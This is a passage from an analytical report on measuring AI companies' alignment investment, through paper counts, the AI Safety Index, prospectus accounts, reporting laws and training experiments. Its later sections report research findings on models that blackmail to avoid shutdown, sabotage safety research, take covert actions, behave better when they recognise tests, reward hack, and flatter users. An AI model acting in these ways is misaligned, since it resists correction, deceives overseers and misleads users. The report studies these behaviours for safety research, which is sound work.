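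Removing those 16 outputs would take away about 2 percent of the review's links, and still only about 5 percent if the 13 outputs on training a model's character and the 11 on written specifications of its behaviour were also removed. Removing the people would take away more than 500 FTEs.

This is probably because most post-training staff produce models rather than papers. A publication count can therefore be close to a narrow count even when it includes post-training. This doesn't always happen, since Delaney and colleagues assigned 39 percent to human feedback. Their category was wider, and they covered only three large companies, over a period when RLHF was newer.

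Someone from AE Studio, whose work the review covers, reported that the titles of three listed outputs appeared to have been made up by a language model, although the links were correct. Such mistakes matter little to a reader looking for a paper, but they are a reason to check a sample before compiling statistics from a list this large.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Finke described the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of the same exercise. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

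The institute's staff first collected evidence available by 3 June 2026 from company policies, research papers, model documentation, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not.

Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then read the evidence and gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. They worked from written descriptions of what each grade meant, but could decide how to weigh the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get a company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and DeepMind 2.01, both a C.

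Product safety and existential safety are in separate domains. "Current Harms" covers results on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use, among other things. "Existential Safety" covers a company's strategy for very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Current Harms | Existential Safety |
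|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| DeepMind | C | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |

A company that used InstructGPT's methods to train a better-behaved model could improve its grade for current harms, but it would get little credit for existential safety. Scores on current-harms tests can also rise because a model is more capable. Grading the two domains separately is one of the index's best features, but the overall score hides the distinction. Moving from a C to a B on current harms adds a sixth of a point to that score, as much as moving from a D to a C on existential safety. For readers who care about alignment investment, the domain grades are therefore more useful than the overall score.

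### What the institute counts as safety research

The experts who graded existential safety received a count of each company's safety publications. The institute based the count on a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman and extended it to the end of May 2026. The count includes research on interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous abilities if it could plausibly help prevent a large-scale disaster. It leaves out research focused on capabilities and papers about models making up answers.

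This rule is stricter than the one Delaney and colleagues used. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman called the list pickier than theirs and more focused on extreme risks. Stein-Perlman also admitted to being somewhat inconsistent about what to include and to mostly ignoring collaborations with outside researchers. InstructGPT came out in 2022, a year before the institute's table begins. A similar paper today would probably not qualify unless it dealt with supervising much more capable models.

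The table below sets the counts beside Finke's trends.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Safety's share of publications, according to Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | Falling |
| DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | Rising slightly |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | Rising |

Anthropic's safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Finke found that safety's share of its posts was falling. Both could be true if Anthropic's other posts increased even faster. That would be a reason to doubt that Anthropic had lost interest in safety research, because writing more about its products doesn't reduce the amount of safety research a company does. DeepMind released fewer safety publications each year, but safety's share rose slightly. Differences in what Finke and the institute counted as safety could explain some of this, as could a change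 in how much other research DeepMind published.

The grades don't follow the counts closely. Anthropic had 46 publications in all and OpenAI 28, but both received a D+, while DeepMind had 40 and received a D. The experts were judging whether the companies were ready for extremely capable AI, and they found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for it. One expert also objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A company could therefore invest heavily in research and still receive a D+ if the experts considered that research inadequate.

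### The survey question that nearly settles it

None of the 37 indicators directly measures safety staff, computing power or money. But the Future of Life Institute did ask the right question about staff in its survey. It asked companies to list each team working mainly on technical safety research, with its approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff, counting each person once. It also asked them to distinguish "immediate product safety", with RLHF as the first example, from "forward-looking/fundamental research". By that distinction, the people who made InstructGPT would probably count as product-safety staff, even though they belonged to OpenAI's alignment team.

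Complete answers would have given the public a narrow count and something close to a company count for each business, using the same definitions. Only Z.ai gave a number. It reported a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who worked on product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people worked on them. Anthropic named four research areas, including alignment science and safeguards, and said there were more. Neither company said which of its teams did product safety.

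Z.ai's answer also shows that publication counts can mislead. The institute found no qualifying safety publications from the company, so a count of papers would have suggested that nobody there worked on safety.

The experts sometimes gave credit for having safety staff. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received slightly higher grades for their safety frameworks because they had dedicated safety teams. But a company gains little from disclosing exact staff numbers if it can get that credit without them, and a small number might embarrass it.

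The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Disclosure also affects the score directly, because information sharing is one of the six domains. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Anthropic received its best grade, a B+, in this domain. Openness is valuable, but two companies with identical safety research could get different overall scores because one disclosed more about it.

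### What publication counts can show

Paper counts best measure what a company gives to other researchers. A published method for catching deception can help people at universities, government institutes and competing companies, while an unpublished one helps only its owner. By that measure, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI have contributed far more than the other six companies in the index. A few missed papers would not explain the gap.

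Counts are much less reliable as a measure of how a company divides its effort. The missing capability research makes safety's share of publications close to meaningless, however well the titles are classified. The number of safety papers is a better guide, provided that the same person applies the same rule to the same sources each year. A rise from 7 to 20 at one company is then decent evidence that it is doing or sharing more research. Companies differ in what they publish and where, so a difference between 46 papers at one and 40 at another is not good evidence of anything. Even for yearly comparisons within one company, the list of sources needs updating. OpenAI launched its own alignment blog in December 2025, so an analyst who kept reading only the main blog could soon find a decline there like the one Finke found at Anthropic.

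Papers also differ greatly in how much work they represent. Finke suggested weighting them by number of authors or some other measure of effort, which would give more credit to a large project that produces a single paper. This weighting still wouldn't count the work of everyone who now applies InstructGPT's methods.

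## Money, company filings and legal reporting duties

Staff and chips are measured in different units, but a total in dollars could cover both. Company accounts also have an advantage over blog posts because auditors check them and investors can sue over false statements in a share prospectus. Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public.

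### What Anthropic's prospectus separates out

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a public share sale, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". That duty doesn't commit it to spending any particular amount on safety.

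Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives the main operating expenses for the first half of 2026. The last row before the total is the total minus the other rows.

| Operating expense, January–June 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 8.95 |
| Personnel | 3.15 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 |
| Everything else | About 1.7 |
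| Total | About 17.0 |

None of the three large lines measures safety spending. Even if Anthropic had labelled part of the remaining $1.7 billion as safety, that part would be well below its total safety spending, because its biggest safety costs are pay and computing power.

Anthropic did divide its computing bill by use. Most of it went to research and development (R&D), and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This helps show how much the company invests in future models, but R&D includes both training a model to write better code and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Some safety work probably falls outside R&D. The table shows where various costs would most naturally fall, though Anthropic may allocate some differently.

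| Safety work | Where the cost would probably appear |
|---|---|
| An alignment researcher's pay | Personnel |
| Experiments on models that deceive | Computing, R&D part |
| Refusal training | Personnel, and computing for R&D |
| Classifiers that scan customers' conversations | Computing, customer-service part |
| Closing a paying customer's account | Lower revenue |

The last row could involve a lot of money. According to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. When Anthropic closes such an account, it gives up future sales, which would not appear as an expense. Not all of those forgone sales would be a sacrifice for safety, since customers can break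 the policies without endangering anyone.

Another cost may never appear in Anthropic's accounts. Franzen notes that some of the company's agreements with outside model evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. US accounting rules generally require a company to record such a loss only once it is probable and the company can estimate it. Accepting that risk may well be a real concession to get outside scrutiny, but in most years it would add nothing to expenses.

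Ordinary accounting isn't designed to combine these pieces. US rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense, but not to divide it by the purpose of the research. Newer rules on business segments require companies to report significant expenses that they regularly show to their chief decision-maker. A safety total might fall under those rules if Anthropic's chief executive regularly received one and it was large enough to matter, but the company would have nothing to report if it never calculated the total.

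The rules on staff give companies similar discretion. A prospectus must give the number of employees (Anthropic had 5,300 at the end of September) and describe any staffing measures that management uses to run the business, if they would matter to investors. Anthropic warned that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values, so an investor could reasonably want to know how many people do safety work. But Anthropic makes the initial decision about whether such a number is important enough to disclose.

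Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic treated alignment mostly as a routine problem and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That seems a fair criticism of the filing but weak evidence about the budget. Anthropic wrote the prospectus to sell shares, and some buyers would see a large safety budget as money they wouldn't get back. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic said it would use the proceeds for infrastructure, operating costs and staff, categories broad enough to include any amount of safety work.

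### Estimating the bill from outside

Without a published figure, outsiders have to estimate one. Stephen McAleese did this in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023). For companies, he multiplied the estimated number of safety staff by an estimated cost per person. He then added philanthropic funders' grants to researchers elsewhere.

Anthropic's accounts now allow a rough estimate of its cost per employee. Its personnel expense was $3.15 billion for six months, or $6.3 billion a year, which is about $1.2 million for each of its 5,300 employees. The true average was probably higher because the company had fewer employees earlier in the year. The average covers everyone from recruiters to chief scientists and probably includes pay in shares.

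The method can be tried on OpenAI, using McAleese's figure of 15 researchers for a narrow count and Zico Kolter's figure of 200 staff for a company count. This assumes that OpenAI's staff cost about as much per person as Anthropic's. The table counts OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, as a single year's spending.

| Count | People | Staff cost | With the grant |
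|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 15 | $18 million | $25.5 million |
| Company | 200 | $240 million | $247.5 million |

The grant makes up 29 percent of the narrow total but only 3 percent of the company total. Someone using the narrow count might therefore conclude that OpenAI relies heavily on outsiders for alignment research, but the grant would look minor in the company count. OpenAI writes that it invests heavily in its own alignment and safety research but gives no amount, so the grant is the only exact figure in the calculation, and it is also the smallest.

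Grants are also easy to count more than once. The Alignment Project typically gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million. An analyst who added together OpenAI's spending, the fund's budget and the recipients' salaries could count the same money three times.

If competition for researchers doubled their salaries, a company's estimated investment in alignment would double, even with the same people doing the same work. Comparisons over time are therefore better when they separate the number of people from the cost of each.

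The biggest omission is computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. McAleese's 40 researchers at Anthropic would cost about $48 million a year at $1.2 million each. If they used 1 percent of that computing and infrastructure, it would cost about $400 million a year, about eight times their pay.

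Doubling the team to 80 people would add $48 million, while raising its computing share from 1 to 2 percent would add $400 million. An estimate based on salaries alone could therefore miss most of the investment and most of any cut. It has some value for small nonprofits that do theory, where salaries may be nearly the whole budget, but for a company with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, it reflects little more than the number of staff.

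### The demand for a third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted safety funding comparable to capabilities funding.

If more than half of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for six months went to R&D, a third of the R&D part would be at least $1.5 billion, before any salaries. Forty researchers would cost about $24 million over the same period. Anthropic's total safety investment is certainly larger than their pay, because they use chips and have colleagues outside the narrow count, but it would need to be more than sixty times their pay to equal a third of R&D computing.

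Bengio, Hinton and colleagues listed research on overseeing capable systems and keeping them honest, making models behave predictably in new situations, and understanding how models work internally. They also included tests for dangerous abilities, ways to make society more resilient to misuse, and methods for reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations. Oversight research plainly qualifies. Refusal training could too, particularly if it makes a model more resistant to attack, and some work on tone might qualify under the reference to different populations' values.

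They usefully limit these problems to ones that companies can't solve just by training bigger models with more computing power, and that probably won't disappear as systems become more capable. By that standard, a project that makes a coding model more reliable mainly by making it better at coding shouldn't count, but a project that stops the model from hiding its mistakes should, because a better coder might hide them more skilfully.

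A company that ignored this limit could comply largely by relabelling. For example, it might have an R&D budget of $9 billion and spend $600 million on the research problems that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues listed.

| What the company counts as safety | Safety total | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the listed problems | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Also refusal training and release tests | $1.5 billion | 17% |
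| Also training that makes coding models more reliable | $3.0 billion | 33% |

The company has met the target without changing its spending. It could also meet the target by shrinking the R&D budget used to calculate the share. If it reclassified $7.2 billion of large training runs as "infrastructure", its R&D budget would fall to $1.8 billion, and the original $600 million would be a third of it. OpenAI changed its description of its 20 percent pledge from "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety", which shows that companies do revise such definitions later.

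The demand could still be useful if a funder fixed the definitions in advance, required separate figures for each kind of work, and checked that a rise in safety's share came with new projects. Even then, the one-third figure is based on a judgment about how urgent the problem is rather than a calculation of how much money safety researchers could use well.

### What companies have to report by law

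US state laws on advanced AI mostly require plans and incident reports. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also describe the internal governance that ensures they follow the framework, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't require them to disclose how many people work on safety or how much they spend on it.

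SB 53 could make the figures that companies publish voluntarily more reliable. It prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company put the size of its safety staff in its framework, it would have a legal reason to get the number right, although it could still choose a broad definition of safety staff.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It includes duties to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor may need to find out who does a company's safety work to judge whether the company follows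 its own plan. That could reveal understaffing to the auditor, but it wouldn't give the public a comparable staff count.

The European Union comes closest to regulating safety resources directly. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing serious risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The code also calls for adequate staff and computing budgets for the teams that evaluate models.

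However, "appropriate" doesn't specify an amount. One company could decide it needs ten evaluators and another a hundred, and both could be right if their models differ enough. Companies send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions about them, but outsiders don't get a table of each company's safety staff and computing power.

The EU already has such a duty for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish a report twice a year that includes how many people work on content moderation. They must break the figure down by official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. Reuters used the first reports in November 2023 to compare X, which had 2,294 moderators for EU content, with TikTok, which had 6,125.

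Those figures may count a moderator who works in two languages twice, and the EU total may include English-speaking moderators who spend much of the day on posts from outside the EU. But people could use a published number when they argued about X's staffing, and anyone who suspected that a company had only a handful of moderators for a particular language could check.

The duty works partly because the law defines moderation by what people do. Moderators detect and deal with illegal content or content that breaks a platform's terms, whether the platform employs them on principle or to keep advertisers. A similar rule for AI companies could require separate staff figures for investigating abuse, building safeguards, refusal training and research on supervising stronger models. Extending the existing rule to chatbots unchanged would mainly count trust and safety staff, and could leave out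 alignment researchers altogether.

### Two official ways to draw the line

Governments have faced a similar problem in deciding what counts as research and development (R&D). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the *Frascati Manual* (2015) for collecting R&D statistics. Under the manual, work counts as R&D if it is new, creative and systematic, has an uncertain outcome, and produces results that others could use or reproduce.

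The manual distinguishes experimental development, which counts as R&D, from product development, the whole process of bringing a product to market. Experimental development is one stage of that process and ends when the work no longer meets the criteria for R&D, even if engineers still have months of work before launch. Routine debugging and maintenance of existing software don't count as R&D.

Refusal training would be partly R&D and partly product development. Suppose a company wants a model to keep refusing harmful steps during a week-long task, and nobody knows whether current methods will work. Researchers try several methods, measure the results and write them up so colleagues can repeat the experiment. This work is R&D, even if the company keeps the results secret from competitors. Once the method works and engineers apply it to the next three models with updated lists of forbidden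 requests, most of the work is product development.

The manual also counts R&D staff by the share of time they spend on research. If each of 100 refusal trainers spent one day a week on experiments with uncertain results and four days preparing models for release, they would count as 20 full-time equivalents of research staff, which is a much better estimate than 0 or 100.

The Frascati criteria don't separate safety from capability. A new way to make models better at algebra is also R&D, and it might be more original than anything the refusal team does. Applying the criteria can show how much of a safety team's work is research, but identifying which research is about safety requires another method.

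The OECD's Rio markers classify foreign aid projects by purpose. Donor countries use them to show which projects support environmental goals, such as limiting climate change or protecting biodiversity. A project gets a 2 if the goal is a principal objective, 1 if it is significant but secondary, and 0 if the project doesn't target it. A goal counts as principal only if the donor would not have funded the project, or designed it that way, without that goal. This is close to the additionality test, although officials apply it to a project's documented aims and not to what a profit-seeking company would have done.

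A programme that a company started specifically to stop models from helping with nerve agents would probably score 2 for safety. Everyday refusal training would more often score 1, since it protects people but also produces a chatbot that businesses will buy. Making refusals sound friendlier might score 0. The same projects could score differently for alignment, since preventing misuse is a separate goal. Rio markers already treat limiting climate change and adapting to it as separate goals, so a company could score safety and alignment separately.

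Scores of 1 cause most of the difficulty. The markers don't reveal how much of a project's money supports the secondary goal, and donors have used different percentages to convert scores into climate spending. Suppose an AI company spends $10 million on the nerve-agent programme, $50 million on everyday refusals and $200 million on training a coding model. If it counts 40 percent of the projects that score 1 and gives the coding project 0, its safety total is

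10 + 0.4 × 50 = $30 million

Now suppose that somebody adds honesty to the coding project's stated aims and raises its score to 1. The total becomes

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = $110 million

The company has added one sentence to a planning document and raised its reported safety spending by $80 million. Similar mislabelling has happened in foreign aid. In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa found that donors had labelled many projects as climate aid that had little to do with climate. They linked the errors partly to donors' political incentives to look generous, and AI companies would have similar incentives.

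Using both methods would help, because the Frascati criteria would remove routine production and the markers would remove research whose main purpose was something other than alignment. Spending on research that passed the Frascati criteria and scored 2 for alignment would be close to a narrow count. Everyday refusal training would still appear in its own row, with its full cost and its score of 1.

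## Experiments on what behaviour training achieves

Behaviour training passes the transfer test if it helps with systems more capable than today's. Nobody can test this directly yet, because those systems don't exist. As a smaller experiment, researchers can train a model to behave well in some situations and then observe it in different ones. If good behaviour doesn't carry over from chat to programming tasks, it probably won't carry over to a much more capable model either.

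Experiments on what behaviour training achieves have had mixed results since 2025. The results depend heavily on what researchers put in the training data, and almost any of them can be unreliable if the model detects that it is being tested.

### Giving advice worked better than practising restraint

In 2025 Anthropic published tests using fictional scenarios in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one, a model that handles a company's email discovers that the person about to shut it down is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train out the blackmail and similar misbehaviour.

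The main comparison started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved at an average rate of 22 percent across three staged scenarios that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Anthropic published the scenarios after Sonnet 4's pretraining, so the pretraining text couldn't have described them.

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted temptation. This only reduced the rate to 15 percent. They then produced better transcripts by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts still resisted temptation, but it was more likely to explain its reasons. Training on these transcripts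 reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

The researchers also wrote conversations much less like the test. In these, a user has a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gives thoughtful advice but faces no temptation of its own.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
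| The AI resists and explains why | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest practice set, with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that practice on the staged temptations did not reduce misalignment on audit measures held out of training.

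A similar pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on practice scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the controlled experiments.

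In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude reread each one alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. The misbehaviour rate was about 1 percent with this step and 19 percent when the researchers skipped it. So most of the benefit came from the content of the advice, and very little from the conversations simply being about ethics.

Kutasov and colleagues got further gains by training models on text that wasn't conversation. Documents about Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment on small models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

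This is the best evidence so far that behaviour training can affect behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. But the researchers acknowledge that they worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models, don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

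If alignment investment were measured by computing power, the practice set would count as by far the larger investment, even though it achieved less. Training on its 85 million tokens takes roughly 28 times as much computing as training on 3 million.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents during midtraining, the stage between learning to predict text and post-training. A model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the researchers trained it to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and tool use, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI.

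The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't strictly conflict. The results may differ because Anthropic's documents described a particular character, Claude, and its later training taught the model to be that character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had some other name. If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on how fully a model adopts the character, which may vary between situations.

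### Training against scheming, and models that recognise tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied a more direct approach in September 2025. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), they wrote a set of principles against deception and covert action, and trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about those principles before acting.

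Scheming is hard to measure directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They tested each model before and after the training, using 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

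In another experiment, the researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and then gave it the training against scheming. The model mostly stopped pursuing the goal, but they still found misbehaviour when they searched harder.

However, the models may have recognised the tests, since their written reasoning often mentioned that somebody might be evaluating them. Schoen and colleagues found that believing they were in a test led models to take fewer covert actions, so the researchers couldn't rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

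A model that recognises tests can score better without behaving better in use. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 10 percent of the time otherwise, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 percent when it recognises 80 percent of tests. If a later version recognises 95 percent, they will measure 0.5 percent, a fourfold improvement, although the model would still misbehave 10 percent of the time with real customers.

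Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be a real case of a model that scores well because it recognises tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recalled that Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 percent on Anthropic's misalignment tests. He attributed this to the model having become vastly better at noticing the tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, some of the misbehaviour came back. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on practice temptations, which is another reason to discount its score.

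Jan Leike thought that test recognition had only a minor effect on the improvement in Claude models during 2025. The advice experiment gives this view some support. If Sonnet 4 had merely learned to spot staged temptations, the practice set should have taught it that best, but the advice conversations improved its results on the wider audit more. Recognition can improve with each new model, though, so a judgment about 2025 may not hold for later ones. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, warned in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that test recognition might weaken the company's alignment assessment.

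These experiments also do not address the danger that most concerns Evan Hubinger in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which is that a model will acquire its own goals during long real-world tasks and hide them. A goal planted by researchers is at best a rough substitute for one the model acquired itself. Schoen and colleagues wrote that their study did not address a model that deliberately pretends to be aligned.

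### Safe in conversation, unsafe at work

The clearest failure of transfer comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where cheating would work.

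The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained it to, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When they asked it to help write code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

The model then went through ordinary RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. It behaved well in later conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted on its own. Somebody who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

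The experiment shows that one round of behaviour training can fix how a model acts in one setting and leave it almost unchanged in another. The 12 percent figure doesn't estimate how often a released Claude model would commit sabotage, because the researchers had told the model about the cheats and picked vulnerable tasks.

The paper also shows that better training can help. More varied safety training largely eliminated the misbehaviour, and preventing the cheating eliminated it too. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also helped. The model still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Apparently the model had been learning that it was the kind of AI that does forbidden things, and the instruction stopped it from learning this.

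Anthropic seems to have had a milder version of the same problem in its products. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's blackmail mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. That had been enough when customers mostly chatted with Claude. Once the model had tools and a job, it tended to fall back on what it had learned about AI behaviour from the internet, including from science fiction.

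The researchers made a fairly simple change to existing chat exercises, adding descriptions of tools and writing more varied background instructions while leaving the user's harmful request as it was. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour in the staged temptations improved noticeably faster during training than with the plain chat exercises alone.

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is describing the team's experience, not reporting a measurement, but his assessment carries weight because he works at the company with the most favourable published results. It is also seven months more recent than *Teaching Claude Why*.

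The two accounts are reasonably consistent. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, and several that looked sensible had little effect, so "often generalizes poorly" is a fair description of their search. A company that stopped at its first attempt would have had a model with a 15 percent misbehaviour rate, despite training it on 10,000 transcripts of impeccable behaviour.

### When the target was users' approval

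Behaviour training can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that this reward, combined with its other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

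OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. The update scored well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release.

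This was an accident, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figure for how much more the model flattered people, but nobody disputes the direction of the change. Counting all post-training as alignment investment would include both the work on this update and the work of undoing it. Anyone making a good tally would have to exclude training that aims only at approval, or at least ask what stops approval from turning into flattery.

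### What the safetywashing study measured

Safety benchmarks may not be a better guide to alignment than users' ratings. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, had already cast doubt on many of them, as well as on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

Their capability score was the weighted combination of capability tests that accounted for as much of the variation between models as possible. To compare it with a safety test, they measured how well the two rankings of the models agreed. With n models, and d standing for the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

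1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the rankings, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent, which is close to MT-Bench's 78.7 percent. A correlation of zero would mean that a model's capability rank didn't help predict its safety rank, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

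About half of the safety tests had high correlations. They included TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and ETHICS, which largely tests knowledge of what most people consider wrong. Larger models have more of the knowledge both tests require, whether or not they are better aligned.

By contrast, scores on tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks had low correlations with capability. So did scores on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records whether a model lies or grabs power to win. More capable models got considerably worse safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more of the dangerous material.

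The choice of measure could decide whether calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, correlated strongly with capability. The Brier score, which also improves when the model gets more answers right, correlated almost perfectly with capability. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a low correlation with capability.

Some of the same researchers built a better honesty test the following year. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure, so a model can't do well just by knowing more facts. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, as one would expect from the earlier study when a test separates accuracy from honesty.

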